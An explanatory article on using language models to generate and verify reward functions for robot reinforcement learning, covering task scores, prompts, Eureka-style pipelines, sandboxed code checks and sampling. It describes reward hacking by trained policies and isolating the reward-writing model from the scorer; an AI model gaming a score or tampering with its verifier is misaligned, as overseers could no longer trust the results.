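# Using language models and automatic verifiers to design reward functions for robot reinforcement learning

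## Reward functions in robot learning and the case for automating them

Robots can learn to walk, grasp or balance by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out movements, scores each one with a piece of code called the reward function, and gradually shifts towards movements that score higher. The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the reward function, and good ones are hard to write. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write many reward functions for a task, and a separate test to choose which ones to keep.

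### Reinforcement learning with a walking robot

Suppose a four-legged robot is learning to walk forward. Many times a second, its sensors measure the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body, and how fast the body is moving. These measurements are the state. The robot then sends a command to each motor, and that set of commands is the action. The policy is the learned controller that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. After every action, the reward function takes in the state and the action and returns one number. For walking, that number might be the forward speed minus a small penalty for energy use.

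Training does not maximise the reward of the next instant. It maximises the discounted return, which is the sum of all the rewards in an attempt, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first time step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its original value. At γ = 0.8, a reward only ten steps away counts for about 11%. Because training maximizes the sum, a good policy can include low-reward steps, such as tipping off balance to begin a stride, if higher rewards follow. For the same reason, a small reward that the robot can collect forever may add up to more than a large one that takes effort to reach, which people who write reward functions often overlook.

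Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of practice. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) gave each simulated walker 2 million time steps with one common learning algorithm. A physical robot acting fifty times a second would need about eleven hours to take that many steps, not counting falls and repairs, and would learn only one policy. Researchers therefore train in simulators that run many copies of the robot in parallel on graphics processors. In *Eureka*, which describes a system that uses a language model to write reward code, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) report that one such simulator, IsaacGym, speeds up learning by up to three orders of magnitude.

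### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward gives a robot credit only when it succeeds. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) wanted a wheeled robot to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The sparse reward for that task is 1 if the robot comes within a set distance of the goal and 0 otherwise. This reward describes the task accurately but is hard to learn from, because an untrained robot that wanders about scores 0 nearly every time, whether its attempt was slightly better or slightly worse.

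A dense reward also gives credit for progress. For the same robot, Chiang and colleagues summed six weighted terms: a fixed penalty per time step, the remaining distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, clearance from the nearest obstacle, and a bonus for reaching the goal. Almost every movement therefore changes the total.

But the robot can now raise its total reward in ways that have little to do with reaching the goal. Chiang and colleagues warn that agents learn to exploit badly shaped rewards or to end the attempt early. If every step carries a penalty and a crash ends the attempt, crashing at once may lose the least reward. Potential-based shaping, a restricted family of dense terms, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the terms that people improvise usually carry no such guarantee. Designers therefore work by trial and error, as Faust and colleagues describe for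 a simulated humanoid. They start with a simple reward such as distance travelled, train a policy, and find that the humanoid runs with flailing arms or rolls along the ground. They then add a term for energy or for an upright torso, adjust the weights, retrain, and check the behaviour again.

### The reward design problem

What the designer is looking for in this loop has a compact statement:

R* = arg max F(A(R)), over all R in 𝓡

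𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration, and R is one of them. A is the learning algorithm, together with its settings and the simulated world it runs in. It takes R and returns a trained policy, A(R). F is the task score. It runs the trained policy and returns a single number, such as metres walked or the share of attempts that succeeded. The "arg max" picks out the reward function with the highest score, which is called R*.

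R provides a reward at every time step during training, and the algorithm changes the policy to collect more of it. F measures the policy's performance and affects training only through the choice of R, so it can be as sparse as the designer likes. The designer can always use F itself as the reward. This works on easy tasks, but on hard ones the algorithm never encounters a success, so the policy learns nothing.

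No formula gives a reward function's score from its text, so evaluating one means training a policy under it from start to finish and measuring the result. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports that one such evaluation takes hours on robot control tasks and a full search takes hundreds of hours. Policy training takes so much longer than the other steps that the paper measures a search by how many reward functions it tries. The usual shortcuts for slow searches help little here. Adjusting the numbers in a reward function and watching the score can tune its constants but cannot add a new term, and fitting a statistical model to predict the score would itself take many training runs.

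The answer also depends on A. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a toy world called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry. It cannot eat while thirsty, and once it has drunk, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by score, then changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one of the most extreme cases, a reward function that averaged about 94,000 points at γ = 0.8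 averaged about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. Robot tasks may be less sensitive than this toy world, but the result is a good reason not to speak of the best reward for a task without naming the learner.

### How practitioners write rewards

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the previous year. They came from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two US universities, and twelve had designed their latest reward function for a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Most judged the result by watching the trained agent, and seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward.

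The survey's tallies do not support another figure attributed to it, Ma and colleagues' claim that 89% of respondents called their own rewards suboptimal. The survey asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and four of the 24 said no, which leaves at most 20, or 83%. The 89% probably comes from counting marks instead of people, since respondents could mark several answers and 31 of the 35 marks went to some version of "yes". With only 24 respondents at four institutions, the exact percentage means little. The general finding that trial-and-error reward design is common is safer, because an earlier review of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, which Booth and colleagues cite, found it in every publication covered.

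The user study was more revealing than the survey. It gave 30 participants, mostly graduate students with reinforcement learning experience, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was the wrong behaviour for at least some placements of food and water. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and gave it 1.0, gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and penalised the other states. Under that reward, the best plan is to stand at the water and drink forever, because 0.3 per step adds up and the walk to the food risks a penalty. The participant had ranked the states sensibly but forgotten that the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. Most of the others (83%) also set their numbers by ranking how good each state was. Nearly all participants (97%) shaped the reward, even though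 the available algorithms could learn the task from the plain sparse reward.

### Automated search before language models

The idea of automating this loop is older than language models. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) set out the formulation that later work adapted. It drew on evolution, in which animals inherit rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, while selection acts on reproductive success. The paper therefore distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness that an outside observer measures, and defined the optimal reward function as the one that yields the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. Its fitness function covers the agent's whole history, including early mistakes, whereas F in the formula above usually scores the finished policy.

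They invented Hungry-Thirsty to test this and searched 3,240 reward functions by brute force, running each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Although fitness gave no credit for drinking, every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. The best results came when the reward for being only hungry was 0.04 higher than the reward for being both hungry and thirsty. Reward functions that made water too attractive produced agents that were rarely thirsty but seldom ate.

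Brute-force search stops working once a reward function has more than a handful of numbers in it. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the better ones. In the same grid world, the evolved reward programs beat the best reward found by brute force, partly because they could use any number instead of choosing from a preset list. Adding irrelevant random variables to the inputs slowed the search only a little. The longer follow-up study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), suggested that such a search might be most useful for agents that face many different environments, agents in changing environments, and agents with short lives.

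Work on robots and simulated bodies took a narrower approach, in which a person wrote the reward terms and a computer tuned their weights. Chiang and colleagues did this with their six navigation terms. Each trial trained a policy with one set of weights and scored it by how often it reached the goal, and the results of earlier trials guided the choice of the next set. The policies trained in a single simulated space, 23 by 18 metres, with no moving obstacles. In much larger simulated buildings with moving obstacles, they succeeded 26% more often than the comparison methods, and policies from this search also steered a physical robot. After finding the reward, the method fixed it and searched for the best network size. Booth and colleagues suspect that this order is a mistake, because the best reward depends heavily on the rest of the learning set-up.

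Faust and colleagues applied the same search to four standard simulated tasks, with up to 1,000 training runs per search, 100 at a time. They used a simple score, either distance travelled or height reached. On the hardest task, a humanoid, tuning the reward improved the score by 489% over a baseline that tuned the learning algorithm's settings instead. The gain was relatively small on simpler bodies. At 2 million steps per run, a full search takes 2 billion simulated steps.

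A related technique, population-based training, adjusts such weights while a population of agents is learning. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes using this technique to learn dense rewards for a team-based video game and to balance dense rewards in simulated soccer.

Weight tuning can only adjust terms that are already in the template. Genetic programming can invent new terms, but it does so through random changes, with no information about what a variable called "fingertip position" refers to.

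### Generators and verifiers

A language model can take a plain-language description of the task and the simulator's code and write a complete reward function, including terms that no template listed. The model is the generator, and each reward function it writes is a candidate until it passes an independent check. Writing a candidate takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the candidate may not be any good. Ma and colleagues found that first attempts sometimes failed to run, and that those that ran could still score badly.

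The verifier judges candidate reward functions independently of the generator. It may be a check that the code runs, a task score in simulation, a model that watches video of the robot, a person, or a trial on hardware. The generator can be wrong most of the time, because a bad candidate wastes a training run and is then discarded. The verifier must be more reliable, because the search keeps whichever candidate scores highest, even if the score is undeserved. Li and colleagues therefore isolate the scoring program from the language model that proposes rewards. The model can read past scores but cannot change them or run the scorer.

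Reward hacking means earning a high reward or score without doing what the designer intended. A likely example comes from Faust and colleagues. The search selected one simulated humanoid for its total on the benchmark's standard reward, and that humanoid jumped and fell in a loop. Another, selected for height, rose steadily to just above kneeling.

A policy that exploits a flaw in R earns a lot of reward but scores poorly on a good F, which exposes the flaw. In the humanoid's case, the flaw was in F itself, so the search kept whichever of up to 1,000 training runs did best on the wrong measure.

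## Defining the score that candidates are judged by

The designer has to choose the task score, F, before the language model writes any reward code. A designer who chooses it after watching trained policies can easily end up with a score that fits whichever policy looks best. The score also affects how well the search works. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for comparing methods of this kind, tested 30 design choices and found only four that clearly helped, including ranking candidates by task success.

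To write a score, the designer turns the task description into arithmetic on quantities the simulator already tracks, such as positions, angles and speeds. They pick a quantity and a tolerance, decide what ends an attempt early, and average the result over many attempts.

### Scores for manipulation and locomotion

Most manipulation scores count successes within a tolerance. In the Eureka study, Ma and colleagues give the exact score for each of their 29 tasks. When one simulated hand throws an object to another, the score for an attempt is

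F = 1[distance from object to target < 0.03]

The bracket equals 1 if the object comes within 3 cm of its target and 0 otherwise. Its average over many attempts is the success rate. Tolerances vary a lot between tasks. Two hands swinging a cup succeed if the cup's rotation is within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of the target. A single hand turning a cube has to get within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and its score is the number of targets it reaches in a row.

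Even a one-line score needs checking against the task description. The text for the DoorCloseInward task, which comes from the underlying benchmark, describes opening a closed door, but the score apparently checks that the door is shut. A language model that followed the text would write rewards for the wrong behaviour.

Locomotion scores usually measure how closely the robot follows a commanded velocity. Eureka's score for a four-legged robot is

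F = −(error in linear velocity + error in turning velocity)

A perfect score is 0. The formula has no term for falling over, which matters if the errors are averaged only over the steps the robot stays up. Li and colleagues add a penalty for falls in the study that introduced their search method, ARBO. The penalty equals the commanded speed for each time step that a fall cuts from the attempt.

Suppose an attempt lasts 1,000 steps at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. One robot walks the whole way with an error of 0.2 m/s. Another keeps its error to 0.1 m/s for 100 steps and then falls. If the score counted only the steps before the fall, the robot that fell would look better, at 0.1 against 0.2. If each step after the fall counts as an error equal to the commanded speed, its total error is 100 × 0.1 + 900 × 1 = 910, or 0.91 per step, which is much worse than the other robot's 0.2. This penalty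 is reasonable because a robot standing still has the same error.

### Why the score is not used as the reward

Li and colleagues trained policies on ten two-handed tasks using the success signal itself as the reward, with the same training settings as for the generated rewards. The policies succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. They never succeeded on five of the tasks, and their highest success rate was 6%, for closing a door. Policies trained on the best rewards that ARBO found averaged 91.8% on the same tasks. Sparse rewards like the success signal are usually hard to learn from because an untrained policy almost never catches an object or stacks two blocks by accident.

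Some scores that give a value at every step also make poor rewards, even though they are reasonable measures of a finished policy. *RF-Agent* (2026), a study of another search method, includes a simulated four-legged "ant" whose score is its forward speed. Policies trained on that score alone reached 0.14, while policies trained on an expert's reward reached 6.75. Forward speed doesn't measure whether the ant is in a position to keep running. A quadcopter told to hover near a point ended up 1.35 away from it when the score was the reward, against 0.08 with the expert's reward. The likely cause is that the score is never positive, which creates an incentive to crash early.

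### The human-normalised score

Speeds, distances and success counts have different units, so a plain average across tasks means nothing. Ma and colleagues put their results on a common scale with the human-normalised score:

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

"Method" is the task score of policies trained on the generated reward, "human" is the score with the expert's reward, and "sparse" is the score when F itself serves as the reward. A result of 0 means the generated reward did no better than F, and a result of 1 means it matched the expert. For the ant, *RF-Agent* reports 7.10 with its best generated reward, which gives (7.10 − 0.14) / (6.75 − 0.14) = 1.05. The same calculation for two other tasks shows what can go wrong:

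| Task | Sparse | Human | RF-Agent | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running | 0.14 | 6.75 | 7.10 | 1.05 |
| Hand turning a cube | 0.04 | 8.56 | 14.09 | 1.65 |
| Arm opening a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 10.7 |

The cabinet result is a real improvement, from 11% success to 79%. But the expert's reward scored only 0.07 higher than the sparse one, and the formula divides by that difference. The standard deviations of the two baseline scores are about as large, at 0.07 and 0.08. If the expert's reward had scored one standard deviation higher, the normalised result would have been 5.4.

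This one task accounts for more than half of the study's headline average of 2.68 over seven tasks. Without it, the average is about 1.34, and RF-Agent's lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.68 to about 0.15.

Ma and colleagues ran into the same problem when one cabinet reward scored 11.98. To calculate the 52% average improvement they report, they limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3. The upper limit stops one task from dominating the average, but the lower limit treats a reward that did worse than the sparse one as if it had tied. The raw scores should appear next to the normalised ones, because a normalised score doesn't show whether the robot can do the task. On the cabinet task, matching the expert would still mean failing 89% of the time.

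### What makes a score usable

A search computes the score for every candidate, so scoring has to take little time and labor. In the ARBO study, training and scoring one candidate for a two-handed task took between 23 and 134 minutes on average, depending on the task. A few more seconds of arithmetic per candidate would not matter, but having a person watch videos of all 128 candidates in a search would add a lot of work.

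The score also has to be repeatable. On the cabinet task, rewards from one method in the RF-Agent comparison averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.50, so a single training run is weak evidence of which reward is better. Li and colleagues fix the random seed during the search so that the same reward code always gets the same score. A reward can score well because it happens to suit that seed, so they retrain the winners on five other seeds.

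Partial successes are harder to score. If every early candidate scores zero, the scores don't distinguish near misses from complete failures. *RF-Agent* reports that this often happens on complex tasks, and adds the language model's own estimate of how promising each reward is, which is not an independent check. Partial credit in the score itself is safer but easy to get wrong. In one Eureka task, two hands must push two blocks to separate goals. The score is 1 for both blocks and 0.5 for the left block alone, but 0 for the right block alone.

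The language model that writes the reward can see how candidates are scored, as long as it cannot change the scoring. Li and colleagues show the model the scoring code and tell it not to copy that code mechanically into a reward. The reward code also needs limits, because it runs alongside the simulator. It should be able to read an object's position but not set it.

The hardest property to ensure is that only the intended behaviour raises the score. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid reached at least 75% of the benchmark's score, but the two raters, who both co-wrote the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed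 on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Hand-written cheats like the hopping policy need no training, so they are a good way to test a score before a search begins.

### Building a score for a trotting robot

In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together and the two pairs alternate. Suppose the designer asks a four-legged robot to trot at 0.3 m/s and scores only its average speed.

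Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, used a speed test like this, although they had not asked for any particular gait. An attempt succeeded if the average speed was within 15% of the command. At 0.3 m/s, two of their policies passed every time while bouncing up and down with a gait close to a bound, in which the front legs land together and then the hind legs. A speed-only score would also pass a robot that:

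- surges at 0.6 m/s half the time and stands still the other half
- paces, moving both left legs and then both right legs
- drags its hind legs, an example that Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give in *ROOT*
- travels in the right direction while facing backwards, if the score measures speed relative to the ground

Four terms, each between 0 and 1, rule these out, but each one gives the designer more to define:

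| Term | What it rules out | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| V: speed error at every step, measured from the robot's own heading | Surging and stopping, facing backwards | A commanded speed, a tolerance, and a warm-up period to ignore |
| S: share of the attempt completed | Lunging and falling | A definition of a fall and a length for the attempt |
| C: foot contacts | Bounding, pacing, dragging legs | A way to detect contact and a rule for the gait |
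| M: smoothness | Trembling and stamping | A limit on how abruptly the joints may move |

The contact term is the hardest to define. One simple version is the share of time steps on which both feet in each diagonal pair are in the same state (both down or both up) and the two pairs are in opposite states. The second condition rules out a robot standing still, whose diagonal feet also match. A bound fails because both front feet are down together, and a pace fails because the diagonal feet do not match. A robot that drags both hind feet fails because the two pairs can never be in opposite states.

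Even this rule lowers the score of a fast trot, in which all four feet briefly leave the ground. The simulator also has to detect when a foot is on the ground. For some of their gaits, Sadikoglu and colleagues count a foot below 5 cm as touching, with a fallback threshold for each foot and a five-step smoothing window.

A score based only on speed and survival can miss a wrong gait. One of Atasever and colleagues' policies was supposed to change gait with speed. It stayed up and held its speed in every test from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, but it used the wrong gait at the five slowest of the nine speeds. Adding an energy term to the score would not have fixed this. At 0.3 m/s, one of the bouncing policies used less energy per metre than a policy with the right gait produced by the same reward-writing method (0.91 against 1.10 on their scale).

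The designer still has to combine the terms into one score. Sadikoglu and colleagues grade a trot by multiplying survival (S), speed tracking (V), contact (C) and smoothness (M). A robot that drags its hind legs might score S = 1, V = 0.95, C = 0.1 and M = 0.8, while one that trots clumsily scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Averaging the terms puts the dragging robot ahead, 0.71 to 0.65, but multiplying them puts the trotting robot ahead, 0.18 to 0.08. The drawback of multiplying is that one bad term pulls the whole score towards zero, so early candidates become hard to tell apart.

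### Is the score as hard to write as the reward?

By this stage the trot score looks a lot like a hand-written reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a study of racing-game agents by a different group from Eureka's, argues more generally that designing the score is not necessarily simpler than designing the reward directly. Its examples include a humanoid doing a backflip and a driver who wins races "while maintaining good sportsmanship", which most people would recognise but few could write a formula for.

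Judging a finished behaviour takes less detail than guiding a robot towards it. A score can ignore every intermediate step, and it only has to put the candidates in the right order. In one of Eureka's tasks, a robot uses two hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The expert's reward adds up the distances from ten fingertips to two handles, then switches on another term once both hands are close. Policies trained on the expert's reward succeeded 11% of the time. The score only checks whether the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket. When candidates were selected by this score, one round of revision by the language model produced a reward whose policies succeeded 91% of the time.

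That example also shows the weakness of the reply. The score is short partly because it doesn't check whether the kettle tips or any water comes out, so a robot that holds the kettle level beside the bucket passes.

The reply works well when the outcome is what matters and the simulator can measure it, such as whether an object reaches a target. It is much weaker when the manner of the movement matters, because the designer then has to anticipate each way of doing the task badly and add a term for it. The score for the itch-scratching robot, for example, would have needed a limit on force. The reply also fails when no early candidate succeeds at all, because the designer then has to add credit for progress, which means solving much of the original reward-writing problem to write the score. To judge good sportsmanship, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues have a model compare videos of the trained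 agents instead of writing a formula, and a person comments on the one it picks.

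## Prompting a language model to write candidate rewards

Once the designer has fixed the task score, a language model can write reward functions that might raise it. The prompt has to give the exact names and formats of everything the code will use, and the model has to return the function in a form the training program can call.

### What the model receives and returns

Most current prompts resemble the one that Ma and colleagues wrote for Eureka. It includes a description, often a single sentence, of a task such as making a four-legged robot follow randomly chosen velocities.

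The prompt also includes code from the simulator, because the model needs the names of variables, such as the one that stores the robot's forward speed, to use them in a reward. A script automatically copies only the code that computes the robot's observations, which keeps the prompt short and leaves out the simulator's inner workings. The format of this code can vary widely. In MuJoCo, a different simulator, a humanoid's observation is an unlabelled array of 376 numbers, and comments in the code explain what the positions hold. Ma and colleagues changed only one formatting instruction in the prompt for this case, and the resulting reward still led to a higher forward speed than the official one (7.68 against 5.92).

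The prompt also shows an example function signature, the line of code that gives a function's name, inputs and outputs. It forbids any input that the environment does not define. Without that rule, the model might write a reward that depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, even if the simulator does not compute that distance.

The function must return the total reward and a dictionary that lists each term's value by name. The learning algorithm uses only the total. The search program uses the named terms to record how each part of the reward changed during training, which helps the model revise the reward later. If the model rescales a term, for example with an exponential, it must also name the scaling constant so that a revision can change that one number.

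Eureka's first prompt omits the learning algorithm and its discount factor, although the best reward can depend heavily on both, as the Hungry-Thirsty experiments showed. The model gets this information only indirectly, from training results.

In the ARBO study, Li and colleagues give the model much the same material in files that it can open and search. One file holds the complete environment code, which the model can read but not edit. Another records every earlier candidate with its score, per-term values and any error message. They also warn the model in the instructions that a rising reward does not in itself mean progress on the task.

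### Three designs from 2023

The earliest of the three designs gave the model the least freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, split the work between two calls to a language model. The first call fills in a template that describes the robot's motion. For a four-legged robot, the template has blanks for torso height, tilt, heading, speed and the timing of each foot. If a user asks the robot to stand on its hind legs, the model might fill in a torso height of 0.65 m and an upward tilt of 90 degrees. The second call turns the completed template into calls to preset reward functions, which add up to

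R = −Σ wᵢ n(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the gap between a measured quantity, such as torso height, and its target. The function n turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the term's weight. The model picks the targets and can switch terms off, but it cannot add new ones.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The system reliably handled 90% of them, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model called ready-made movement skills. The template contributed to this result. Without it, a model writing a reward for opening a drawer often rewarded the open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

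The system uses a controller that repeatedly plans the next few movements in simulation instead of training a policy, so the user can watch the result immediately and ask for changes. This approach has three drawbacks. Someone has to write a template for each type of robot, the reward cannot change partway through a task, and users struggle to put some goals, such as walking gracefully, into words.

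In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) let the model write the whole reward function. Their prompt describes the simulator as a short set of Python classes. The robot class, for instance, lists the gripper's position, how far open it is, and a function that checks whether it is holding an object. The prompt also lists the usual components of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from the gripper to the object and a penalty for large movements.

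This freedom lets the model write rewards in stages, for example rewarding the robot for lifting a cube only once the gripper holds it. To test whether stages mattered, Xie and colleagues removed every if-statement from the experts' rewards, leaving sums of terms. The sums did about as well as the generated rewards on three short tasks but failed on three harder ones. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on generated rewards matched or beat those trained on the original expert rewards.

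With a worked example from a similar task in the prompt, the model separated the stages of the cube tasks more clearly. On a door-opening task, however, it left out the term for the door's movement, and the policy learned less well than without the example.

Text2Reward still needs an expert to write the class description. Its reward functions also return only a single number, so the search has no record of the separate terms.

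Eureka replaced the class description and examples with the simulator's code. For comparison, Ma and colleagues built versions of Language to Rewards for their 29 tasks. One of its rewards for the running humanoid set targets for torso height, speed and heading, and had a human-normalised score of 0. Another, for pouring from a kettle, produced a policy that succeeded 7% of the time. Ma and colleagues gave Language to Rewards some help by building its preset functions from parts of the expert rewards where they could. But they also gave all the terms equal weight and trained policies by reinforcement learning, whereas Yu and colleagues had designed the method for a planning controller. The results are good evidence that preset terms are too limited for these tasks, but weaker evidence about the original system.

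| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person prepares | A template and preset functions for each type of robot | A short class description of the simulator | Source code that exposes the state variables |
| What the model writes | Targets for the preset terms | A full function that returns one number | A full function that returns a total and named terms |
| Main gain | Predictable code and immediate results | Stages and conditions | Little preparation for a new task |
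| Main loss | No new terms | Expert time, and no record of each term | Uneven candidates that need a score to sort them |

Most of the newer systems here follow Eureka. *RF-Agent* reuses Eureka's opening prompt and describes it as common to such methods. *MLREF* (2026) uses nearly the same wording but requires the answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read easily. *CoRe* (2026) adds the requirements that the total reward stay between −1 and 1 and equal the sum of the named terms. The prompt in *RDA* (2026) includes the success condition, and its instructions for revising a reward call for a large one-time bonus on success.

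*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a class description to request a function that measures progress. For designers who have no source code to share, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) uses written descriptions of the system and its goal. This method also has no preset task score, so a language model has to help judge the results.

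Free-form reward code written by a language model can be shorter than what experts write. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of a robot hand that turns objects by touch, the generated rewards outperformed the human-written baseline with about a tenth as many environment variables and a quarter as many lines. Functions that short are fairly quick for a person to check.

### A walking reward that favours standing still

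Here is the kind of function a model might return for a four-legged robot that should walk at 1.0 m/s:

```python
def compute_reward(forward_vel, command, torques, joint_vel):
    tracking_scale = 0.25
    effort_weight = 0.005

    error = command - forward_vel
    tracking = torch.exp(-error**2 / tracking_scale)

    power = torch.sum(torch.abs(torques * joint_vel), dim=1)
    effort = effort_weight * power

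    total = tracking - effort
    return total, {"tracking": tracking, "effort": -effort}
```

The tracking term equals 1 at the commanded speed and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A robot moving at 0.6 m/s has an error of 0.4 and receives exp(−0.16/0.25) = 0.527 per step. A robot standing still has an error of 1.0 and receives exp(−1/0.25) = 0.018, which is 0.509 less.

The effort term penalizes mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed. A motionless robot receives no penalty because its joints are not turning. So if the penalty for walking at 0.6 m/s is more than 0.509 per step, standing still earns more reward.

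Suppose the robot uses 240 watts at 1.0 m/s and proportionally less at lower speeds. At 0.6 m/s it uses 144 watts, the penalty is 0.72, and the total is −0.193. At the full commanded speed, the penalty rises to 1.2 and the total is −0.2. Under these assumptions, no walking speed earns more than standing still. Both terms look reasonable, and only their relative size is wrong.

One repair lowers `effort_weight` to 0.001. Another keeps the original weight but changes how the terms combine:

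```python
total = tracking * torch.exp(-effort)
```

Effort now reduces the tracking reward by a percentage, so it can no longer push the total below zero. The three versions pay as follows per step:

| Speed | Original | Lower weight | Multiplied terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 m/s | −0.081 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 m/s | −0.193 | 0.383 | 0.257 |
| 1.0 m/s | −0.200 | 0.760 | 0.301 |

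With the lower weight, the reward is highest at about 0.97 m/s, very close to the commanded speed. But a robot moving forward very slowly earns slightly less than one standing still, because the tracking curve is almost flat that far from the target. This could hinder learning early in training.

Multiplying the terms removes that dip, so the reward rises steadily as the robot speeds up from a standstill. But the reward peaks at 0.85 m/s, so the robot would settle well below the commanded speed unless the designer also lowered the weight. The designer would also need to change the dictionary, because the rule in *CoRe* requires the terms to add up to the total, and these two no longer do.

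Ma and colleagues show similar edits to a reward for a hand turning an object. The language model raised one scaling constant from 20 to 30. It also replaced the raw distance between fingertips and object with an exponential that is largest when they are close. The second change was badly needed because the printed code had added the distance to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away.

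### Checking that the code runs

Training a policy can take hours, so it is worth spending a few seconds first to find out whether the reward function works. Xie and colleagues went through 200 generated functions by hand, half of them written with a worked example in the prompt:

| Result | No example | With example |
|---|---|---|
| Used an attribute of the wrong class | 6% | 4% |
| Used an attribute that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
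| Syntax error or mismatched array shapes | 3% | 3% |
| Used the wrong package | 1% | 1% |
| Ran without error | 87% | 90% |

Most of the errors were about the simulator, not Python. These rates come from an early version of GPT-4, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

The first precaution is to run each generated reward function in a sandbox, an isolated process where faulty code can do little damage. The function might otherwise loop forever, overwrite a file or move an object in the simulator. A time limit, no network access and read-only copies of the environment prevent most of these problems.

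A test program can call the function inside the sandbox on dummy inputs, which are made-up arrays of the right shape. The function should return one finite number per robot. The inputs should include zeros and very large values, since a reward that divides by a distance, for example, will fail when the distance is zero.

Some mistakes need a more specific test. If the model had left out `dim=1` in the walking reward, the code would add up the power of every robot in the simulator and penalize each robot for the total. PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic, would raise no error, and the output would still have the right shape. With 4,096 robots training in parallel, the effort penalty would be thousands of times too large. A test can catch this by changing one robot's torques and checking that the other robots' rewards stay the same.

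When a check fails, the program can send the error trace back to the model and ask for a corrected version. The trace includes the faulty line, which is often enough for the model to fix a wrong variable name. Xie and colleagues repeated this until the code ran, and the error rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero. The loop needs a limit on retries, in case the model keeps making the same mistake. Li and colleagues store the trace with the failed candidate, which still counts against the search's budget. They note in their instructions that a crash doesn't show whether the idea behind the reward was good.

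A reward function can pass all of these checks without making sense. As printed, the revised code in Ma and colleagues' hand example would pass them, but its penalty for turning the object too fast barely discourages fast spinning. The penalty starts at an angular speed of 0.5, is largest just above that threshold, and then shrinks. It subtracts about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.001 at 1.5.

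### Why systems request several candidates at once

Requesting several candidates at once is another way to deal with broken code. If a fraction p of the model's functions run, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of K samples runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each sample has a probability p = 0.3 of being a working function, four samples give a 76% chance of at least one, and 16 samples give a 1 − 0.7¹⁶ = 99.7% chance. Ma and colleagues used batches of 16 and found at least one runnable function in the first batch for every environment. *PROF* (2025), which generates rewards for learning from recorded demonstrations, samples in parallel for the same reason.

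The formula overestimates the chance of success when the failures share a cause. If a comment in the simulator's code gives the wrong shape for an array, all 16 functions may fail in the same way. In that case, returning the error trace to the model works better than drawing more samples.

A reward function that runs may still be useless for training. Suppose 30% of sampled reward functions run and 10% of those train a good policy. Each sample then has a 3% chance of being good, and a batch of 16 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one good function.

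### How much the choice of model matters

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 as its generator. Scores fell, but the rewards still matched or beat the expert ones on most of the tasks compared. The paper describes these tasks inconsistently, as the nine standard Isaac tasks in the main text and as two-handed manipulation in the appendix.

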